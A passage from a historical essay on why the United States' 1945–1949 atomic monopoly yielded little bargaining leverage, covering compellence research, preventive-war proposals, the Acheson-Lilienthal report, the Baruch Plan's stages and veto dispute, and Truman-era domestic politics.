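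Their other objection is that the recorded threats are a biased sample, because countries know who has nuclear weapons before they get into a dispute. Suppose ten countries consider defying a nuclear power. Seven decide against it because it is too dangerous. The other three care enough to go ahead, and when the nuclear power threatens them, they refuse to give in. Anyone who counts only the threats will find three failures out of three, although the bomb prevented seven disputes. Downes and Glaser therefore expect the size of each side's arsenal to predict little about who wins once such a crisis is under way. They expect the result to depend more on which side shows during the crisis that it cares more.

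They make an exception for surprises. Japan went to war in 1941 without knowing that it would face atomic bombs. The Soviet Union knew about the bomb from its spies before Hiroshima and made every later decision with it in mind. By the time Baruch presented his plan, the bomb could probably no longer shock Stalin into a concession.

Downes and Glaser doubt that the bomb led countries to make concessions before anyone threatened them, which the data would miss. They argue that a government would make a large concession only over something important, so others would notice, and that it would usually do better to wait and see whether the threat came. They know of no examples. The Soviet withdrawal from Iran is perhaps the closest case from the monopoly years, but it has other explanations.

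The United States never clearly tried to force the Soviet Union to accept international control, so none of this research includes such an attempt. Downes and Glaser classify the American signals over Berlin in 1948 as deterrence and leave them out. Sechser and Fuhrmann's 19 detailed case studies start with the Korean War, after the monopoly had ended. The numbers are useful mainly as a warning against assuming that a huge military advantage easily wins concessions, since nuclear compellence fails about 70 percent of the time even under Downes and Glaser's more generous definition.

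### Why countries without the bomb take the risk

Countries without nuclear weapons challenge nuclear powers surprisingly often. China attacked American troops in Korea in 1950, and Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973. *Tempting Fate* (Avey 2019) counts 16 wars between a nuclear and a nonnuclear country from 1945 to 2010, and 19 in which neither side had nuclear weapons. Sixteen is a lot if a nuclear monopoly is supposed to make weaker countries give in. But the comparison doesn't show that the bomb makes no difference to the risk of war, because there have always been far more pairs of countries in which neither has nuclear weapons, and because nuclear powers tend to be large countries with disputes all over the world.

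Avey argues that using nuclear weapons can hurt the attacker even when the target can't retaliate in kind. It may destroy what the attacker wanted, harm the attacker's friends, turn other countries against it or encourage them to build bombs of their own. A nonnuclear country can therefore challenge a nuclear one as long as the threat it poses isn't serious enough to make using the bomb seem worth those consequences. It can fight for limited aims, for instance, or get other countries to restrain its opponent.

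Avey's theory makes the odd prediction that weak countries have more freedom to fight a nuclear power than strong ones do. A weak country can't threaten a nuclear power's survival, so it gives that power little reason to use the bomb. The Soviet Union could have overrun Western Europe, so it had to be very careful about using its army. The theory fits Berlin well, but Avey built it partly from that case, so the fit is not an independent test.

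The theory also helps explain why the monopoly helped the United States so little in the UNAEC. Stalin could refuse a treaty without sending soldiers across a border. His refusal put the United States in no immediate danger, and no president was likely to bomb Moscow in response. The Soviet bomb project was a much greater threat to American security, but it advanced slowly and in secret, so Washington never had an obvious moment to act.

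### Proposals for an ultimatum

Some people wanted the United States to threaten war openly. George Fielding Eliot, a military commentator, favored an ultimatum to the Soviet Union. James Burnham, a former Trotskyist turned anticommunist, argued in *The Struggle for the World* (1947) that only a monopoly could keep atomic weapons under control. He wanted the United States to use its monopoly to establish its leadership over the world before the Soviet Union had bombs, and he accepted that this could mean war.

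The idea also had some support inside the government. Groves wrote in January 1946 that if Americans were truly realistic, they would not let any country that was not a firm ally have atomic weapons, and would destroy its ability to make them. He seems to have thought they were too idealistic to do this.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later one of the best-known campaigners against nuclear weapons, argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it would not accept international control. In the 1950s he denied having supported preventive war, but in a 1959 BBC interview he conceded that he had favored the threat. Scholars still disagree about what he wanted. His defenders point out that he expected the Soviets to give in without a war. But he also said in the interview that a person can't make such a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called.

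Russell was right about that, and it was the main practical problem with an ultimatum. The United States would have had to be ready to fight, but it was poorly prepared. In mid-1948 a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the crews together could prepare only two a day. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command late that year, he ordered a practice attack. Half of the simulated bombs missed by more than 10,100 feet, nearly two miles, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to destroy its target. The planners also lacked detailed information about targets inside the Soviet Union, so they could not be confident of finding the Soviet bomb program, let alone destroying it.

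The Soviet army could have answered an attack by taking Western Europe. An ultimatum to end the Soviet bomb program would have put America's allies at risk in order to protect them from a bomb that did not yet exist. The threat of destruction would also have given Stalin more reason to keep the program, which was his only prospect of matching the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe include a successful preventive strike, or coercion that stopped the Soviet program, among the "most distant" ways history might have led to international control.

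Truman's government also felt little urgency. An ultimatum makes sense only if the lead is about to disappear, and many officials thought it would last for years. Truman disliked the idea of using the bomb again. In September 1948 he approved a policy of being ready to use atomic weapons in a war, but told Forrestal he prayed he would never have to decide to use them.

The government examined preventive war more directly after the Soviet test. NSC 68, a policy paper of April 1950, rejected it partly because a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans. It also concluded, as Harmon's committee had, that atomic bombing alone would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender. That August the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned the speech. A week later Truman told the country that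 preventive war was "the weapon of dictators." The Soviet Union had the bomb by then, so his words are weaker evidence of what he would have said in 1946. But the military objections had been stronger in 1946, when the stockpile was far smaller.

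## What the American plan asked of each side

The United States offered the Soviet Union a deal rather than an ultimatum. Both governments publicly agreed that eventually no country should have atomic bombs, but they disagreed about who should go first and what should happen to a country that cheated.

### Why inspectors would not be enough

Five consultants wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, in about seven weeks. They were Lilienthal, Oppenheimer and executives from a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric. They agreed unanimously that the obvious solution would fail. Under that solution, countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise.

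A country takes much the same steps to produce nuclear power as to build a bomb. It mines uranium, refines it, and enriches it or puts it in a reactor. An inspector at a reactor can see that it makes plutonium, but not what the government intends to do with the plutonium later. Inspectors would therefore have to follow the material from the mine onward and catch anyone who diverted it.

Inspection would take a lot of people. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single plant that enriched uranium by diffusion, one of the methods in use at Oak Ridge. The inspectors would have to question employees of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked, probably including students. Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else. The inspectors would also need to know as much as the people they were watching, since nobody can search for a factory that works on a principle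 they have never heard of. But good physicists would not want to spend their careers as policemen, and the consultants thought the job might instead attract the sort of man who had once joined a Prohibition squad.

They worried most about rivalry. A government that suspects its neighbor of cheating has a reason to cheat too, so the treaty would create the temptation that the inspectors were supposed to control. A week after Baruch presented his plan, the British weekly The Spectator (1946) accepted much of this reasoning and agreed that inspectors would not always know what to look for.

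### What the Authority would own

The consultants wanted an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, to do the dangerous work itself. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and own the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. Only the authority would be allowed to research atomic explosives.

Uranium was the key to the scheme because it is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can be turned into bomb material, but only with a good deal of uranium. An Authority that controlled all the uranium could therefore prevent anyone from making a bomb.

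Ownership would also make cheating easier to recognize. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be illegal, and inspectors would not have to work out whether the ore was for peaceful use. The consultants called the opening of such a mine a "red light." A cheating government would also have to hide everything else it needed, from refineries to bomb factories, which the consultants thought was impossible on a scale large enough to matter.

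Some inspection would remain. The Authority's geologists would need access to every country to look for uranium. If the Authority suspected a secret plant somewhere it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the government to let the Authority in. The consultants admitted that this idea raised many questions.

Countries and companies could keep the safer activities, such as making radioactive tracers for medicine and running small research reactors. Eventually they could also run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would lease to them. Denaturing meant adding something that made the fuel useless for bombs but still good for power. The consultants expected about half of all atomic power to come from these stations and the other half from the Authority's own plants.

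The consultants were too optimistic about denaturing. Less than two weeks after the report came out, Groves had gathered Manhattan Project scientists to assess how much safety it offered, according to a press release in the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, notes that 25 years later nobody had shown that it worked in practice. Wu adds that uranium turned up in places where nobody had expected it in 1946. The Authority would therefore have had more places to watch than the consultants thought.

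### Warning and a fallback

A government could seize the Authority's plants on its own territory. The consultants did not think United Nations guards could stop this. They wanted instead to spread the plants and stockpiles around the world so that no country had many more than its rivals. If the Soviet government seized the plants in the Soviet Union, the United States could take over the ones in America.

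A country that seized a plant would still need time to make a bomb. Wu quotes a member of the group that drafted the report, who imagined the ruler of "Ruritania" throwing out the Authority's staff. The ruler would need about a year to produce a bomb, and before then the other members would go to war with conventional weapons and bomb the plant.

Suppose every country needs 12 months to make a bomb after seizing a plant, and the others respond one month after the first seizure. The first country then has a lead of only one month, compared with the four years the United States had in 1945. But if it has prepared in secret and needs only four months, while the others still need 12, its lead grows to nine months. The scheme would therefore work well against a country that suddenly decided to cheat, but less well against one that had prepared carefully.

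Plants on Soviet territory were perhaps the most valuable thing the Americans had to offer. In 1946, as the consultants acknowledged, other countries could only trust in America's good intentions or build their own bombs. With plants inside its borders, the Soviet Union could make a bomb fairly quickly if the United States broke the treaty. But the Authority would build those plants only after it controlled the uranium, so the Soviet Union would have to wait for this protection.

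### How the stages got into the plan

The consultants' first draft said little about the order in which countries would hand things over, except that a survey of uranium had to come first. Acheson's committee wanted more detail, and Wu reports that Groves asked for a schedule showing where Americans would stand if "someone suddenly doublecrossed them." The consultants feared such a schedule would make the plan look American and imply distrust of other countries. They wrote the extra section anyway because they thought someone else would write it if they refused.

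The Acheson-Lilienthal report left most of the timing open but distinguished two kinds of steps. Some had to come in a particular order for the Authority to do its job. It could not control uranium, for instance, until it knew where the uranium was. Others could come earlier or later without weakening the system, and their timing would mainly affect whether governments accepted it. The plan required the United States to stop making bombs at some stage, but not as soon as the Authority opened. Acheson's committee left the timing of that step to be settled later.

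### Baruch's changes

Baruch, whom Truman had chosen partly to reassure Congress, complained that the consultants had designed only a warning system. Lilienthal agreed that it was one, but he and Acheson argued that absolute security was impossible. Baruch insisted on punishment. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, his speech to the UNAEC, called for a treaty with fixed penalties for five offenses:

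- possessing or using a bomb illegally
- possessing or separating bomb material illegally
- seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed
- deliberately interfering with the Authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a license or in breach of one.

Baruch left the severity of the penalties to the nations, but he said that no country should be able to veto them. Under the UN charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block action against itself or anyone else. Baruch wanted them to give up that power for atomic offenses only. He argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared secretly, so there would be no time for a long debate.

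Baruch also narrowed the Authority's role in mining. Mining executives had lobbied him against international ownership, and Fred Searls, a mining engineer on his team, doubted that anyone could manage every deposit in the world. Baruch replaced ownership of the mines with "dominion," a vaguer word, and said the arrangements would depend on the deposit. In a later memorandum, the Americans explained that the Authority would own all the uranium produced, but countries could still run their own mines. This suited the mining companies, but it brought back part of the problem the consultants had tried to remove, because inspectors would again have to check whether mine owners were reporting all their ore.

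Zaidi and Dafoe list an early survey of Soviet resources among the central elements of Baruch's plan, but Baruch inherited it from the consultants. They had already written that control of raw materials was the first job the Authority must undertake, while Baruch called it only one of the Authority's "earliest purposes." The survey became one of the most criticized parts of the American offer, although the consultants were the more conciliatory group and had a technical reason for wanting it.

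### Gromyko's counterproposal

On June 19, 1946, Gromyko proposed a treaty that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons. Countries would destroy their existing bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each would pass its own laws to punish violators. His proposal left the veto unchanged and called for two committees, one to arrange the exchange of scientific information and the other to study how to enforce the ban.

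Gromyko's proposed ban would have applied to every country, but only the United States had bombs to destroy. The Soviet Union would have given up the right to build one, and at first nobody could have checked whether it was complying. Wu quotes a description of Gromyko's proposals as "no plan at all," because he stated principles but left the form of control vague. The introduction to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, suggests that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily wanting an agreement.

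Gromyko's ban would have required the United States to destroy its bombs, but it covered only weapons, and Soviet delegates later agreed that nobody should destroy the nuclear fuel inside them. The Americans could have kept the fuel, the plants and the people who knew how to use them, so they could probably have rebuilt a stockpile of nine bombs fairly quickly. But they would not have known whether the Soviet Union was secretly building bombs of its own.

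### Where each side would stand if the other quit

Neither the consultants nor Baruch published a full timetable. *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the website Atomic Archive, describes an American plan to reduce the stockpile in carefully defined stages. Baruch's speech contains no such schedule. He said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the existing ones once an adequate system of control was operating effectively.

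Acheson's committee sketched a sequence in the letter that accompanied the consultants' report. The Authority would take over raw materials first, then the industrial plants and finally explosives, and the United States would release the secrets related to each. The table follows that sequence. The last column is an inference from what each country would still have.

| Stage | What the United States gives up | What the Soviet Union gives up | What each side learns | Where each stands if the other quits |
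|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks, before any treaty | Some secret theory | Nothing | The Soviets learn enough to save perhaps a year on a five-year bomb program. The Americans learn little. | The United States has all its bombs and plants. The Soviet Union is free to build a bomb, perhaps a little sooner. |
| The Authority opens and takes control of uranium | Control of its ore and most of its remaining scientific secrets | The secrecy of its uranium deposits, then control of them | The Americans learn where Soviet uranium is. The Soviets learn most of the science and where the Americans get their ore. | The United States has bombs and plants and may still be making more bombs. The Soviet Union can take back its mines, but it has no bomb and has lost time. |
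| The Authority takes over plants and builds new ones abroad | Oak Ridge, Hanford and the knowledge of how to run them | Any similar plants, and the right to keep foreign managers out | The Soviets learn how to make bomb material on a large scale. The Americans see more of Soviet industry. | The United States can take back its plants and probably still has bombs. The Soviet Union can seize the new plants on its territory and may have a bomb within about a year. |
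| The Authority takes over explosives | Its bombs, the Los Alamos laboratory and the bomb design | Any weapons research | The Authority has the bomb design, and no country has atomic secrets. | Both can seize plants. The United States has more people with experience of making bombs. |

Zaidi and Dafoe call the early Soviet disclosures a "hidden U.S. veto," because the United States could abandon the process after learning about Soviet resources and before giving up much itself. That description largely fits the second stage. If the Americans had left then, they would have kept their bombs and gained a map of Soviet uranium mines, at a time when their war planners were short of information about targets. The Soviets would have learned a lot of physics, but their program would have lost months or years.

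But the American advantage would not have lasted through the whole process. The United States would have made the first disclosures during the talks, and Acheson's committee accepted that these might speed up a rival's program. Once the Authority had plants running in the Soviet Union, an American withdrawal would have left the Soviets with the means to make a bomb.

This "veto" was also fairly easy to see. The consultants wrote in a public report, which the Soviet government could read, that the United States would be in a "favorable position" if the plan collapsed at any time during the transition.

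The United States would also have had no legal right to stop the process by itself. Baruch wanted the treaty to fix the stages or say how to move from one to the next, and the UNAEC later recommended that the UNAEC itself decide when each stage was complete. But most of its members sided with the United States, so the Americans could probably have found the votes to delay a stage they disliked. The Soviet Union could have quit too, but until the third stage it would have had much less to fall back on than the United States.

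### Henry Wallace's two cards

Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce and a former vice president, made a similar criticism in a letter to Truman on July 23, 1946, which became public in September. Wallace wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards, which were American ignorance of how far its atomic research had gone and of how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States held much better cards, including bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Yet, he argued, it was asking the Soviet Union to show both cards immediately, after which the United States would decide whether to go on playing.

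Wallace doubted that Americans would have accepted such an offer if only the Soviet Union had had the bomb. He wanted the United States to commit to destroying its bombs at a set time or in return for specific actions by other countries.

Baruch's team answered, correctly, that Wallace had misread the plan, since the treaty would settle the stages in advance and the United States could not change its mind at will. Wallace also overlooked that the United States would have to disclose where its own ore came from, because the consultants expected every country to share what it knew about raw materials when the Authority took control of them. But revealing its mines would be much less risky for a country with bombs than for a country without them. Baruch also never proposed a date for giving up the bombs, which was what Wallace most wanted.

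American officials thought it would be reckless to disarm before inspection was working. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm against it. In an October speech, Baruch asked why America alone should make sacrifices by disarming. According to Wu, the Soviets themselves recognized that a treaty to destroy the bombs could not guarantee a second treaty on control. After the first treaty, the Americans would have had to negotiate for inspections with nothing comparable left to trade.

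This was a good reason to reject Gromyko's sequence, but a weaker reason for refusing to name dates or conditions. The consultants had said that many schedules would work. For example, the United States could have promised to stop making bombs when the uranium survey began, while keeping the ones it had. That would have carried some risk, but much less than destroying all its bombs within three months.

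The delegates never got far enough to bargain over such details. In 1947 they argued about a Soviet amendment that called for the destruction of finished and unfinished weapons, and they could not agree on what "destruction" meant. The American delegate said the real danger was the nuclear fuel left over from the bombs, but the Soviet delegate would not discuss control of the fuel separately from destruction of the weapons.

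### The quarrel over the veto

Baruch cared more about the veto than about almost anything else in the plan. This was awkward for an American, because the United States had strongly supported the veto when the great powers were designing the United Nations. Its government would not let other countries order American troops into a war.

Acheson and the newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann thought the dispute over the veto did not matter. If the Soviet Union broke the treaty and refused to back down, the only punishment that could stop it would be war, and the result would depend on which countries were willing to fight. A Soviet veto could prevent the Security Council from approving the war but could not prevent the United States from fighting, and even without a veto the Council could not make any government send an army.

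Acheson thought protection would come from the warning, which would give other countries time to act. He expected threats of punishment to add no protection and to make the Soviets less likely to sign. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly judge that the veto was "probably strategically worthless." Among the senior officers Baruch consulted, Eisenhower and Admiral Chester Nimitz doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, while General Carl Spaatz of the Army Air Forces supported them.

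Baruch's delegation unintentionally strengthened Acheson's case. In a July 1946 memorandum, it pointed out that Article 51 of the UN Charter already allowed countries to defend themselves against an armed attack, and suggested that the atomic treaty could define "armed attack" to include some of the preparations for one. Under that definition, other countries could have acted against a violator without waiting for the Security Council, so the veto would have given the violator much less protection.

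A rule against the veto might still have had some value. A Council vote would have made a war or an embargo look more legitimate, and could have persuaded hesitant governments to join. The rule would also have stopped a great power from using its veto to shield a small ally. But these benefits were modest, and the demand for the rule let Gromyko defend the United Nations charter when he might otherwise have had to explain what kind of inspection he would accept. Bernhard Bechhoefer, who worked on arms control at the State Department, concluded that Baruch had given the Soviets a chance to oppose the plan "for the wrong reason."

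Dropping the demand would not have been enough for an agreement, because in July 1946 Gromyko also said that the proposed inspections were incompatible with national sovereignty. The Soviets became a little more flexible about voting in 1947, when they suggested that the control body could make some of its own decisions by majority. This might have allowed a compromise on the Authority's daily work, but it did not settle the dispute over punishment.

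### The vote

On December 30, 1946, the UNAEC approved a report by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report recommended that inspectors have unimpeded access to every participating country and that no veto protect a willful violator from punishment. As Baruch had wanted, it did not insist that the Authority own the mines. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviets abstained because the report did not prohibit the bomb. Baruch and his team then resigned.

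The Soviet Union had no veto in the UNAEC, so its abstention did not block the report. The Security Council debated the report early in 1947, failed to agree, and in March sent the problem back to the UNAEC. The Soviet Union used its veto in the summer of 1948, when the other members tried to have the Council approve all of the UNAEC's reports.

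## Why the holder of the lead would not give it up first

Under the Baruch Plan the United States would have given up its bombs last. Nine months before Baruch presented it, Secretary of War Henry Stimson had proposed offering the Soviet Union part of the American lead at the start. Much of the Cabinet agreed, but such an offer became harder to make every month.

A lead helps in bargaining only if its holder will trade some of it. Trading means giving up something definite now in return for a promise about the future. As relations with the rival worsen, that promise seems less reliable and keeping the lead feels safer. Some people also come to defend the lead, such as officers who build their plans around it and voters who don't want their government to give it away.

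### Stimson's proposal

In July 1945 Stimson still hoped to get a lot in exchange for the bomb. In an unofficial paper he gave Truman at the Potsdam conference, he suggested looking for ways to use the American "head-start" to make the Soviet Union less of a police state.

By September 11, the day the foreign ministers met in London, Stimson had changed his mind. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) warned that the Soviets would resent a demand for internal change, making an agreement less likely. He now wanted a narrower deal. After talking to the British, the United States would go straight to Moscow and offer to stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would also impound its existing bombs, provided all three countries promised never to use one without the others' consent. France, China and the United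 Nations could come in later. Stimson thought the Soviets would not take a proposal seriously if it came from a conference with many small countries.

Under Stimson's proposal, the United States would still have had its bombs, though in storage, and it would have kept the plants and the people who knew how to make more. Robert Patterson, who was about to succeed him, pointed out in a memorandum to Truman that the plan did not require telling anyone how to build a bomb.

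Stimson thought that whether the Soviet Union took four years or twenty to get the bomb mattered much less than whether it would then be a willing partner. If the Americans kept negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip," he wrote, the Soviets would trust them less and work harder on a bomb of their own. He admitted that he was gambling on Soviet good faith and might help the Soviets get the bomb a little sooner.

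Stimson never mentioned inspection, which was the weak point of his proposal. He wrote that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him," but trust was a poor basis for a deal with Stalin. The Soviets could easily have seen whether the Americans were holding more tests, but the Americans would have had no way to tell whether a secret Soviet program had stopped.

The Cabinet discussed the idea on September 21, Stimson's last day in office. The notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945) record more support than opposition. Dean Acheson, standing in for Secretary of State Byrnes, who was in London, said there was no alternative. Five others agreed with Stimson, and a sixth agreed but wanted to wait six months. Three opposed it. Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson feared that the United States would give everything and receive nothing, and recalled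 how the country had scrapped part of its navy and then gone to sleep until the Japanese attacked. Attorney General Tom Clark wanted to go on carrying "a big stick."

But they mostly debated whether to give away the secret of the bomb, which Stimson had not proposed. Truman had to point out that they were considering an exchange of scientific but not industrial knowledge. The notes don't show anyone discussing whether to stop making bombs or lock up the existing ones.

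### The "atomic secret"

Many Americans imagined the secret of the bomb was something like a recipe. McKellar (1945), in *Excerpts of Letter from Senator Kenneth McKellar to President Harry Truman*, objected to giving "this formula" to Russia, England, Canada or anyone else. He presided over the Senate and attended the Cabinet meeting.

People who knew more about the project did not believe the bomb depended on a secret formula. Stimson told the Cabinet that the secret would come out on its own. According to the NonPro Archive's summary of Acheson's memorandum, he called secrecy futile and dangerous because the theory was already widely known. The same archive's summary of a letter by Henry Wallace reports him writing that no substantial scientific secret kept other countries from building the bomb.

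The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1946) agreed that the secret was mostly "know how," meaning engineering, precision equipment and especially "top notch" American management. This explanation of the monopoly was flattering, like the one it replaced. They still thought the lead would last, estimating that a great power starting from scratch would need five to seven years if it could get specialized machinery from abroad, and fifteen to twenty if it could not.

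The belief in a secret limited what Truman could offer. The basic science he was willing to share was of little use to the Soviets, who had the Smyth Report and their spies, but to many voters sharing it sounded like handing over the bomb. Sharing it would have done him serious political damage at home and gained almost nothing from Moscow. The public argument was almost entirely about information, which the United States could never take back once it was shared. A pause in production, by contrast, would have revealed no secrets, and the United States could have ended it at any time.

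### Byrnes and the Senate

Byrnes did not want to negotiate about the bomb in the autumn of 1945. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) record that on October 10 he told his colleagues he had begged Stimson not to recommend that the president raise international consultation. He first wanted to see whether the powers could work out a decent peace. Forrestal, the secretary of the navy, asked whether they were going to turn the bomb over to "a piece of paper."

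By December Byrnes had changed his mind. He went to Moscow, where the Soviets agreed to a UN commission. Its list of tasks began with the exchange of basic scientific information and ended with safeguards against cheating. *Time* magazine reported that Byrnes had got the agreement "with no trouble" but had run into a "senatorial hornets' nest."

The senators worried that if the commission took up its listed tasks in order, the Americans would share information first and get safeguards last. Arthur Vandenberg, a leading Republican on foreign policy, went to see Truman and Acheson. According to a newspaper story in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, he came away with what he called an official interpretation that there would be full security at every stage and that Congress would have to approve every phase. These assurances were one origin of the stages that later caused so much trouble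 at the United Nations.

Vandenberg was hard to ignore because a treaty needed two-thirds of the votes in the Senate, which then had 96 members, and the Republicans had more than the 33 senators needed to defeat one. A negotiator can sometimes turn such a constraint into an advantage by telling the other side that the legislature will accept nothing less, but only if the other side badly wants an agreement.

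It is harder to tell how angry Truman was. At his news conference on January 8, 1946, he said he was satisfied with what the ministers had achieved in Moscow. Years later he published a letter to Byrnes dated January 5, 1946. In it he complained that Byrnes had not kept him informed and said he was tired of babying the Soviets. Truman said he had read the letter aloud to Byrnes, but Byrnes denied this. The letter was mostly about Romania, Bulgaria and Iran, so it is better evidence that Truman was losing patience with concessions in general than that he objected to the atomic proposal.

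In February the public learned that the Soviets had been running an atomic spy ring in Canada. Wellerstein (2013) says in *Liminal 1946* that General Groves leaked the story. Groves was not very worried about the ring, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered really important, but the news badly hurt the campaign for less secrecy. The historians Craig and Radchenko argue that Truman was at first willing to consider cooperation but found that it would be political suicide, especially after the spy story. That is a little too strong, since his administration published the Acheson-Lilienthal report the next month. But he now needed someone to protect him from the charge of giving the bomb away.

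Truman and Byrnes chose Baruch, who was 75, rich, and well liked in Congress. Lilienthal wrote in his diary that the news made him feel sick. Baruch's reputation made the Senate more likely to accept whatever he negotiated, but it also made him very difficult to overrule, because his resignation would have alarmed the senators he was there to reassure. Truman and Byrnes therefore had to accept terms that other governments were less likely to agree to.

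### What the military wanted

The Joint Chiefs gave their advice on the UN talks early in 1946, before there was an American plan. They wanted international control out of sensible self-interest, because atomic bombs would do the most damage to countries with concentrated industries, such as the United States. They also saw that the American advantage would shrink, and they recommended "all possible action" before other countries had bombs.

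A page later they wrote that "progress should not be hurried." The United States was to share no specialized technology until satisfactory safeguards existed, and no information about raw materials for the time being. But they said they knew of no realistic inspection system that would ensure against secret bomb-making. Even one that was 99 percent effective would be no guarantee, and the only final solution was a world state, which they considered out of reach. If the Americans had waited for safeguards that met this standard, they would never have shared the technology.

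On August 22, 1946, two months after the Baruch Plan came out, Baruch's team asked a group of American officers for advice. The State Department's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946) show that the two groups had not agreed on what to do with the American bombs. Admiral Richmond Turner pointed out that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy them. The public seemed to think it had, which he felt could be dangerous. General George Kenney wanted to keep a stockpile in trust for the Security Council. Ferdinand Eberstadt, a banker on Baruch's team, doubted that other countries would accept this. He suggested that the United States might keep the bombs at first, then hand them to a United Nations force, and destroy them at the end.

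John Hancock, Baruch's deputy, admitted that the team's thinking on whether any bombs should remain in the world "had not completely jelled." He was much firmer about the rest of the plan and said the team had no intention of compromising on its basic principles. It also had no alternative plan. Eberstadt thought even considering one would be dangerous, because people might conclude that the Americans had deliberately made an unacceptable offer to form an atomic alliance against Russia.

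Kenney also proposed that the UN's Military Staff Committee, which reported to the Security Council, should certify when each stage was complete. He said one merit of this was that it would retain the veto. At the time, Baruch was demanding that the Soviet Union give up its veto over punishment. But Eberstadt liked Kenney's idea, which would have let the United States stop the process before it lost its bombs.

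### Bombs, tests and a new law

The United States went on making bombs throughout the talks, and it tested two of them at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in July 1946. The first exploded on July 1, seventeen days after Baruch's speech. The War and Navy Departments had announced the tests, which were meant to show what atomic bombs would do to warships, the previous December. The UNAEC did not yet exist, so the tests were not a deliberate reply to the Soviets. But the government did not cancel them for the sake of the negotiations. Wellerstein quotes an official history that calls the Bikini operation "the most publicly advertised secret test ever conducted." The government kept the bombs themselves secret but invited the press and even Soviet observers.

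The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on August 1, 1946, put the bomb program under a permanent agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and wrote much of the program's secrecy into law. Senator Brien McMahon's original bill had been fairly open, which was why the Manhattan Project scientists who lobbied for it liked it. In April, after the spy scandal, his committee added a new category of secrets called "restricted data" and gave the military an official role in the commission. The House later made death the maximum penalty for betraying such secrets.

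The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 left room for an international agreement. Truman had asked McMahon in February to make sure that the Atomic Energy Commission could carry one out at once, and the final law provided that a later treaty would override any conflicting part of it. But the act barred exchanges of information about industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. After August 1946, an American president could no longer offer such information as a first step.

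Britain was the first country to suffer from McMahon's bill. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and Roosevelt had promised Churchill that cooperation would continue after the war. In an extract from his memoirs, *Control of Atomic Weapons*, Truman recalls that Prime Minister Clement Attlee feared the bill would forbid sharing atomic secrets with any foreign power, including Britain. The bill did forbid it, and McMahon later said he had not known about the secret wartime agreements. In January 1947 the British government decided to build its own bomb. Congress had cut off an ally that helped make the weapon, so the Soviets had little reason to rely on an American official's assurance that the benefits would come later.

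### Caution or unwillingness

The United States had good reasons to keep its bombs for a while. Its armed forces shrank from about 12 million in mid-1945 to about 1.6 million in mid-1947, while the Soviet army remained the strongest in Europe. *Time* reported in May 1946 that officials saw the bomb as one of the few remaining restraints on Soviet policy. The Soviet Union was also so closed that the Americans could not have discovered a secret bomb program without inspectors, and the Soviets did have one. A government that cared only about its people's safety might well have insisted on working inspection before it gave up its last bomb.

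A government unwilling to give up its lead would also have insisted that the other side go first, so this demand alone can't show whether the United States was cautious or unwilling. Its other conditions are better evidence. A cautious government sets conditions that relate to cheating and that the other side could meet. It also makes concessions that do it little harm, while an unwilling government keeps finding further uses for its lead.

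Admiral Leahy's advice to Baruch looks like unwillingness to give up the lead. In a letter, he argued against any treaty limiting bomb production until inspection had been tested and found effective, which was cautious. But he also wanted to wait until the Allies had ratified peace treaties with their former enemies, because the bomb would be useful in negotiating them. That reason had nothing to do with Soviet cheating. It would have meant waiting until at least 1952, when the peace treaty with Japan took effect, and Germany never got an ordinary peace treaty.

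In July, Truman told Baruch not to throw away the gun until the United States was sure. This instruction is harder to classify because Truman did not specify what would make him sure. He could have meant waiting until inspectors were at work in the Soviet Union, or waiting for a certainty that the Joint Chiefs had already called impossible.

A pause in bomb production was the obvious small concession. Richard Tolman, a physicist who advised Baruch, examined the idea in October 1946 and opposed it. He expected the Soviets to say that the Americans were still making bombs in secret or already had plenty, and he thought that resuming production later would seriously damage international relations (Wellerstein 2012, *The "Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture" (1946)*). According to the Department of Energy, Baruch's aide Franklin Lindsay also concluded that month, after a private talk with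 a Soviet diplomat, that a pause would not persuade the Soviets to accept inspection.

Tolman and Lindsay may have been right about the Soviets, but a pause would have set the United States back very little. Stopping throughout 1947 would have meant four fewer bombs, and the country could have kept making plutonium and uranium to turn into bombs later. Offering a pause would also have shown the Americans something about Soviet intentions, even if Stalin had still refused to discuss inspection.

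Some evidence suggests that American officials were not just looking for an excuse to keep the bomb. At the August meeting, Admiral Turner said that the United States should open all its industrial plants to inspectors if other countries did the same, and Hancock told the officers that the United States could not decide by itself when to dispose of its bombs. The best evidence would have been how the United States acted if the Soviets had let inspectors in, but they never did.

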